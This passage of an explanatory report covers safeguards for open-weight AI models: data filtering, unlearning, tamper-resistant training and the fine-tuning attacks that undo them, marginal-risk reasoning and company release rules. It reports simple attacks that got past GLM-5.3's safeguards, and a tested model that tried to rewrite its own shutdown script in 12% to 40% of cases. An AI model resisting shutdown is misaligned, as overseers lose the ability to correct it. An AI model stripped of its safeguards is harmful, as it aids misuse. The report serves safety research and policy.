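A developer has to choose to filter training data early. If a worst-case test of the finished model reveals a dangerous ability, filtering the data then means retraining the model from scratch. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities, so a developer may not know what to remove.

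### Newer tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest model trained this way was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. To restore the ability after token filtering, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens as after RMU.

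Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they refused few other questions. Models trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

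Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. For a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, but still only about 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

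In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the benefit of suppression grew with model size, but the benefit of filtering alone did not. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering did have more effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained on protein sequences that excluded those from viruses. Reversing the filtering also cost more for larger models, but restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences still took at most about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the right data.

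The results are difficult to extrapolate to the most capable models. As models grew, the share of the original training needed to undo filtering rose in the protein experiments but fell in Rathi and Radford's. The largest of these models has 6.9 billion weights, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Several companies filter the data for much larger models, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective.

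### Tamper-resistant training

Before these filtering results, much of the hope for durable safeguards rested on training a finished model to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues called their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that has already been through unlearning, then rehearses attacks on it. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, and the algorithm adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

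*a* × average of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *G*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack. *D* is high when the attack has restored the dangerous ability, and *G* is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and attacked it in 26 ways. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, where random guessing would score 25%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35%, while models that each used one of four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. But TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions they built, a large loss for a developer competing on quality. A version meant to protect refusals worked much less well. The researchers acknowledged that TAR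 was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated.

### Why durability tests mislead

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence. They repeated three of the original attacks on a published TAR model five times each, changing only the random choices made during fine-tuning. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, but the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

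An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 20%, an attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A defence that stops four attacks in five therefore offers little protection when attempts take little effort.

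Other small changes mattered, including the fine-tuning software, its settings and the wording of the test. An early TAR model scored about 25% when it had to pick a letter, but over 45% when it answered in ordinary prose and somebody read the whole answer. Fine-tuning on biology text that the model wasn't meant to forget also restored much of the missing knowledge. The knowledge can't have come from that text, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed a similar check, which is one of the better reasons to think that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model instead of hiding it there.

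The disagreement was mostly about what a developer should count as success. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average over many attacks. Qi and colleagues examined a version of the work with 28 attacks and noted that 20 were variations on one method with one dataset. They argued that the strongest attack matters more than the average. They are surely right about severe misuse, because one successful attacker can share the result with everyone. They accept that such defences may still make attacks harder or prevent honest users from removing safeguards by accident.

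To make defences easier to compare, *TamperBench* puts 21 models through the same nine attacks.

### Modules that the developer withholds

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that also wants to serve vetted virologists would have to train a second model. Several newer methods instead collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest.

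*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of a model's weights for a chosen subject and lets text labelled with that subject update only those weights. Dangerous documents that the labelling missed still mostly updated the reserved weights, whereas the whole model learns from a dangerous document that a data filter misses.

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, extends the idea to several subjects. In the design described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), each layer has a large core and several small modules, and the label on the training text determines which of them learn from it. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run with four modules yields 2^4 = 16 versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a module worked about as well as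 filtering the training data at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In a separate test, the model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one. These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not their performance on real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

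*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method that works on existing models and is therefore cheaper to adopt. Many large models contain "experts", which are blocks of weights, and use only a few of them to process each token. REX adds new experts, trains them to take over the dangerous subject, and then removes them. The researchers tested it on three models, including ones with 26 billion and 35 billion weights. On the 35-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48 percentage points and changed the general knowledge score by less than three.

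After a further 250 million tokens of training, the REX model's score on that test rose from 32% to 43%, while the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 44% to 78%. This is little evidence of how well REX resists attackers, because the training was ordinary and not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer also keeps the removable experts attached during this training and removes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have those experts to absorb the dangerous material.

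A withheld module also needs protection from theft. If it leaked, people could probably fit it back into the published model.

### Encryption and hardware locks

Other proposals would let people hold a model's weights without being free to use them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt users' requests, so every request would still have to pass through its API. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 4,000 times larger.

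A hardware lock ties a model to particular secure chips. Similar locks exist for ordinary software, but requiring special equipment would exclude many of the people open weights are meant to serve. A developer could also split a model, sending most of its layers to users and keeping the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

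Casper and colleagues do not count any of these arrangements as open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They see the arrangements as possible intermediate steps, useful at best in niche applications.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Stage | Evidence | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pre-training | Standard practice | Low | A handful of fine-tuning steps removes it |
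| Unlearning | After pre-training | Lasts several hundred steps at best against outside testers | Can damage related knowledge | Often hides knowledge without removing it |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | After pre-training | 8 billion weights; 35% on biosecurity questions after attack, against 61–66% for other defences | 10.6 points of general accuracy | Repeating the same attacks brought scores above 60% |
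| Data filtering | Before pre-training | 6.9 billion weights; resisted 305 million tokens | Under 1% of training compute; some harmless text lost | Documents supplied by the user; cheap retraining with the right data |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | During pre-training | 1 billion weights; 20 times the retraining that filtering alone requires | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | About 2 million tokens still undo it |
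| Withheld modules (GRAM) | During pre-training | Up to 5 billion weights; similar to filtering | Extra weights, but one training run for many versions | No test on real tasks or at frontier scale |
| Removable experts (REX) | After pre-training | 26 and 35 billion weights | Under 3 points of general knowledge on Qwen3.5 | Durability result comes from ordinary training, not an attack |
| Homomorphic encryption | At release | Tens of millions of weights | Users depend on the developer's API | Far too limited for large models |
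| Hardware locks | At release | Precedents in ordinary software | Special secure chips | Practical value unclear |

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models. Three concern training data: which harms filtering is suited to, how to extend it to more languages and larger models, and how abilities arise from apparently harmless text. Three concern training methods: making unlearning durable, changing a model's beliefs without side effects, and stopping it from using dangerous documents. Four concern testing, including how to choose attacks and how to examine thousands of models. The remaining six cover staged release and tracing models after publication. O'Brien and Casper, who both contributed to this list, also led *Deep Ignorance*, so their relatively favourable view of filtering is partly a judgement of their own work. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus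 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports much stronger results for filtering than for tamper-resistant unlearning.

### What a developer can claim before release

Current evidence supports a limited claim about a particular kind of attack. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state that its testers made 50 attempts to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, using up to 300 million tokens of specialist text, and that the best attempt scored 38% on a named test. The developer should also say which methods the testers used, how often they repeated each one, and whether they gave the model documents to read.

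A developer cannot claim that a dangerous ability has been permanently removed from a model, or that nobody could afford to restore it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Data may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good material for retraining could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. This would stop most novices but not a well-funded group with its own biologists, and once anybody has assembled the data, others can copy it as easily as the weights. After careful filtering, a developer can therefore reasonably lower its estimate of the risk from novices, but it would be safer to assume that a state programme will restore the missing knowledge.

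## Comparing a release with what is already available

A state programme that could restore a model's missing knowledge might get the same help from a model that is already public. If so, publishing one more adds little harm, however weak its safeguards are, and its marginal risk is low. If *R*(release) is the expected harm once the weights are public, and *R*(baseline) is the expected harm in the situation an assessor compares it with, then

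marginal risk = *R*(release) − *R*(baseline)

The assessor chooses the baseline, and a different choice can reverse the verdict.

### Three baselines

People who argue about marginal risk may have any of these baselines in mind:

- a world without AI, in which people have search engines, textbooks and ordinary software
- the open-weight models that anyone can already download
- hosted models, with or without working safeguards

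In an invented example, a company wants to publish a model that is good at hacking. Testers play a moderately skilled criminal and attempt 100 practice break-ins with different tools. With the new model, they succeed 42 times. The company will publish if the model adds no more than five successes.

| What the criminal has without the release | Successes | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
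| Ordinary tools and no AI | 10 | 32 | Withhold |
| The best open-weight model already public | 38 | 4 | Publish |
| The best hosted model, safeguards on | 15 | 27 | Withhold |
| The best hosted model, safeguards off | 60 | −18 | Publish |

A criminal will use whatever works best, which before the release is the existing open-weight model. Publication therefore adds four successes. The 32 extra successes over ordinary tools are AI's total effect on this crime, and earlier releases account for most of them. The comparison with a safeguarded hosted model would matter more if no existing open-weight model were nearly as useful to criminals, because publication would then give them help they couldn't already get.

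Comparing a release with a hosted model's full ability makes sense only if criminals can reach that ability. OpenAI roughly assumed they could when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, but this isn't true of every hosted model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple attacks that got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

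### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

In February 2024, when Llama 2 was still a prominent open-weight model, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a procedure with six steps, which they based on threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
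2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish how society already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A study that doesn't check what information is already available can overstate how much help a model adds. One study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet.

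Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to child sexual abuse material. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six, meaning that those studies were insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk, not that they were wrong. This finding doesn't show that the risks are low, only that evidence of an increase was lacking. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

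They then worked through two cases of their own. In the first, automated searches for software flaws, they considered the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. Hosted models offered little extra protection, because their developers would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's. Defenders could run the same searches and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

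Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 of them with older techniques. But users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared a fine-tuned model, others needed little skill to use it. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Platforms could still remove the fine-tuned models and the images themselves.

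Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for release. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or account for what people lose when a developer withholds the model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. The report, published on 30 July 2024, advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of models then available (NTIA, 2024).

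NTIA counted a risk from public weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from each of three baselines: closed weights, other technology or smaller models, and weights already public. In the hacking example, this means using the smallest difference, four successes, rather than 27 or 32. NTIA warned that this reasoning did not make it wise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones existed.

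NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while staying ready to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring. The government would collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, some of the evidence would come from research and from audits and disclosures, which the government could make compulsory if appropriate.

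NTIA also identified the main weakness of its plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model is public.

### What has changed since 2024

Open-weight models are now much better at hacking. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself. Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that the attacks the model built from Firefox's security fixes cost roughly $1,000 each.

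There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Commentators gave the name "Black October" to a surge of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described the surge as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but the surge doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed.

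When Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk from software flaws was low, they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe now. The six steps are still useful, but assessors need to repeat them with current models.

The US government still follows only part of NTIA's advice. It does not restrict open weights, but its August 2026 testing framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so officials learn about them mainly after publication. CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The assessment was useful but came too late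 to affect the release. The EU and California have made developers responsible for assessing the most capable models before release.

### How small additions become a large total

A developer can measure marginal risk correctly and still help to create a dangerous total. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, and each release adds 5% to the total risk at that moment. If *R*₀ is the risk at the start, the total after *n* releases is

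*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.05^*n*

After ten releases this is about 1.63 times *R*₀. A rule that allows any release adding less than 10% would pass all ten, even if everyone applied it correctly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The increases also grow with the baseline. From a starting level of 100, the first release adds 5 points and the tenth adds 7.8. Company policies that compare a model with rivals' models can let risk rise in the same way.

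Many releases add nothing to what people can already get, because a better model is public, but the calculation assumes that every release adds something. A company that publishes the strongest open-weight model yet can't claim that its release adds nothing.

One response is to limit the total increase from the starting level. With a limit of 20%, the first three releases would be allowed because together they raise the total by 16%, but the fourth would not because it would bring the increase to 22%. This prevents the slow climb, but it favors whoever publishes first and could encourage companies to rush. Once the total exceeds the limit, a strict rule also forbids a release that adds only a tenth of a percent. An exception for trivial additions would solve that and add little risk, because it would take nearly 500 such releases to raise the total by 63%.

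A regulator could instead review the total periodically. NTIA's monitoring could have done this if officials had kept comparing current conditions with those of 2024, and not just with the latest release. A review after five releases would show that the total had risen by 28%. The regulator could then tighten the rule for the next five but could not withdraw the weights already published, so reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with releases.

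Supporters of open weights can also point out that defences improve. If better defences cut the total by 5% after each release, it ends up about 2.5% lower than it began, but if they cut it by only 2%, it rises by 33%. How much defences improve depends on the type of harm. Companies can repair software quickly, but nobody has a comparable fix for fake sexual images. The benefits of releases also accumulate, and they may justify a higher total for common, moderate harms. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, a fixed limit looks safer than relying on later reviews or on defences that don't exist yet.

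### When a rival will publish anyway

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon publish a similar one. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a version of this argument in June. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren understood the agencies to believe that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and agreed with them.

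If the rival's model is already public and just as useful to criminals, the argument is right, but it is just another way of saying that the marginal risk is close to zero. If the rival has not published yet, withholding at least delays the harm. Suppose a model would cause $10 million of harm a month for two years, or $240 million in total. If a rival publishes an equivalent three months later, withholding prevents only $30 million of that harm.

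The rival might also change its mind. If there is an 80% chance that it publishes after three months and a 20% chance that nobody publishes within the two years, withholding avoids an expected

0.8 × $30 million + 0.2 × $240 million = $72 million

Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the prediction about the rival is wrong. Such predictions can fail, as when Alibaba kept its strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind an API. They can also be self-fulfilling. If three companies each publish because they expect the other two to, all three models become public even if each company would have preferred that none were released.

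The argument is therefore weakest for whichever company is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had become public in April. Lambert expected that existing trouble would have accelerated, with more incidents but no sudden jump to a new level of risk. By the end of October, after the wave of vulnerabilities, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. Even on Lambert's account, keeping the weights private delayed that acceleration. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

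### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models by finding an older hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. Three recent estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), and Raschka, whose overall figures are based on an index of general ability.

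| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Similar hosted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
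| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran each model ten times in a longer test against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contained no active defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

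Lower prices narrow the gap further for an attacker who can keep trying. A full run against the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Lee and Barry used an index that merges several cybersecurity tests into one number. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best hosted models had reached 171, but cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests.

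The estimates also count time differently. AISI compared release dates, whereas Lee and Barry counted back from October. Raschka did both, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so Lee and Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months need not conflict with AISI's estimate of 4.

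AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between the hacking abilities of open-weight and hosted models through most of 2025. The gap then narrowed. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the narrower gap had broadly held, while both kinds of model had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a hosted model from June on three new and better-protected networks.

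Open models trail the best closed models in general ability, but the size of the gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts it at four months for the period since January 2026. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

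The choice of tests can matter more than any of these changes. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that combined 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the public questions, or the questions may have been in the models' training data. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap.

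### What defenders can do in a few months

A gap between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders time only if they can use the stronger hosted models. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the organisations that had it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues call this early access a head start, because GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own decision, and the figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

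Customers are protected from a flaw only once they have installed a fix. If a company takes 30 days to find a flaw and 45 to write and test a fix, and its customers take another 90 to install it, the whole process takes 165 days. With a gap of 150 days, attackers have 15 days to use the new open-weight model against customers who have not yet updated.

The Firefox experiment also shows that a published fix can reveal a flaw to attackers, and that a model that is already public may be good enough to exploit it. In that case, users are at risk from the day the fix appears, whether or not another open-weight model is released. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them. Lambert notes that someone exploiting the Firefox flaw would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

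A few months' warning helps much less against other dangers. AISI warns that its cyber results do not show how far behind open-weight models are in other fields. Even if the gap in biology were also five months, that would be too little warning of a model that could help design a new pathogen. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and a new vaccine developed and distributed at the same speed would arrive too late.

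## Rules for deciding whether to publish weights

A developer needs a rule for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because test results, safeguards and comparisons with rival models do not settle the question. Between July 2025 and December 2026, several companies and a think tank proposed rules specifically for open-weight release.

### What a release rule needs

A usable rule has five parts:

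- a quantity that the developer measures, such as the share of dangerous tasks a modified model completes
- a limit on that quantity
- a margin of safety between the measurement and the limit
- a person or committee with the authority to refuse a release
- alternatives to full publication, for models that fail

The company in the phishing example had all of these except the fourth. The example did not specify who could refuse the release, which matters most when the launch date is close and the people who built the model want to ship it. The alternatives also matter, because if the only choices are to publish or to shelve a model that cost millions of dollars, assessors will be under pressure to read a doubtful result favourably.

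### Why a model can pass as a service and fail as a download

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability limits for open-weight models, partly because developers lose the use of filters and account bans. But even if those safeguards were worthless, published weights would need a larger margin of safety because the developer can't correct its mistakes after release.

The margin has to cover errors in the tests. It also has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model before the developer can next intervene. If *e* is the allowance for test error, *g* the monthly improvement in what people can get out of the model, and *t* the number of months before the developer can act, then

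*M* = *e* + *g* × *t*

In an invented example, the worst-case version of a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The company's limit is 60, it allows 8 points for test error, and it expects better tools to add a point a month. If the company hosts the model, it can respond within two months, so the margin is 10 points and the total is 50. The model passes, even with no credit for its filters. If the company publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the margin is 32, the total is 72, and the model fails. Under this rule, the company could publish only a model that scored 28 or less.

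The answer depends heavily on *t*. If a stronger open-weight model replaces this one after six months, the margin falls to 14 and the model passes with a total of 54. The company would then be relying on somebody else to publish a more dangerous model, which is an uncomfortable basis for a safety decision. The improvement rate *g* is also hard to estimate, since a single new technique can add as much as more than a year of gradual progress would.

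Tse and colleagues write that the margin has to be set differently for open weights but do not suggest a size. The calculation above does not give a universal figure either. It shows that a developer cannot reuse its margin for hosted models, and that the developer should state in its estimate how long it expects people to use the weights.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the best available. Its limits come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Developers then adjust for open-weight release by considering four dimensions.

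| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, under which laws and with what oversight | People can use it anywhere, and the developer can hardly track changes |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | Every kind of user gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do, especially the abilities without which the harm could not happen | The developer has to count what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights |
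| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, and can build local defences |

The framework's "threat source" category covers the four kinds of user described earlier, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A company that hosts its model can try to control which of these users have access, but publishing the weights gives access to all of them.

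The model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the dimensions in combination and do not set a separate test for each. A model could therefore become safe to publish without changing. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders for dangerous sequences, a model with some knowledge of pathogens would be less useful to an attacker.

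A weakness of the resilience dimension is that Tse and colleagues don't explain which society is "the receiving society" when weights are published. Those weights reach every country, including those with poor cyber defences and no screening of DNA orders, so a developer that judged resilience by conditions in Beijing or San Francisco would underestimate the risk elsewhere.

The outcome of the assessment is one of three zones.

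| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for likely modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, then watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host model files take further measures | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts the model while it considers publication |
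| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses |

Open-weight release differs most from hosting in the yellow zone. The earlier framework manages this zone with identity checks, content filters and oversight of customers, all of which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Because the developer cannot manage the risk after publication, it has to use a narrower form of release for a yellow-zone model until the evidence improves. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, and download sites, hosting companies and defenders have to respond.

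The framework doesn't cover the risk that a model escapes human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. They plan to cover it if such evidence appears.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 roughly as the yellow zone describes. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, it first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened access, including through an API, and then published the weights.

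The release shows that a leading open-weight company can accept some delay despite competition. It is harder to tell whether the stages changed anything. Tse and colleagues do not report what the partners found, what result would have stopped the release, or who could have stopped it. The published model later built working attacks from Firefox's security fixes, and simple methods got past its safeguards most of the time. Those findings don't prove that Z.AI was wrong to publish, since it may have judged that the benefits to defenders were greater than the risks. But without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can check whether GLM-5.3 was published because it passed a test or only because the scheduled stages had ended.

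### DeepSeek's policy

In an earlier explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek wrote that it publicly releases all its model weights under the MIT License, which places almost no restrictions on users. On 3 December 2026, the company published a 12-page summary of a new policy that could stop it from releasing the weights of its strongest models. DeepSeek still commits to open weights in general.

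The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned form of release can make the risk acceptable, according to 赵's (2026) Beijing News report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

DeepSeek assesses hosting and publishing separately because published weights do not include the filters on its servers (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes two separate approvals, so a model cleared for hosting is not necessarily cleared for publication. DeepSeek repeats the tests, with the service's filters switched off, on every model it intends to publish.

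A recent evaluation shows why the second round of tests is necessary. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results came out on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Testing only the hosted version, with its filters on, would have missed most of this behavior.

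Testing the model with the filters off still leaves the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights. An attacker can remove those too, so this is not a worst-case test. The most detailed account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), does not mention tests of fine-tuned versions.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It ignores overall rankings because a model that is mediocre in general could still lead in one dangerous area.

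| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | An analysis of how close the model is to the red lines; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
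| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | No publication unless the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red lines, which DeepSeek must record internally; committee approval |

A new ethics committee must approve publication at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

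If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

Each risk estimate has to record the severity and likelihood of harm, the uncertainty and where it comes from, what the release would add to existing risk, and what it would add cumulatively. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, will summarize the results and the reasons for publishing.

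### One model under two rules

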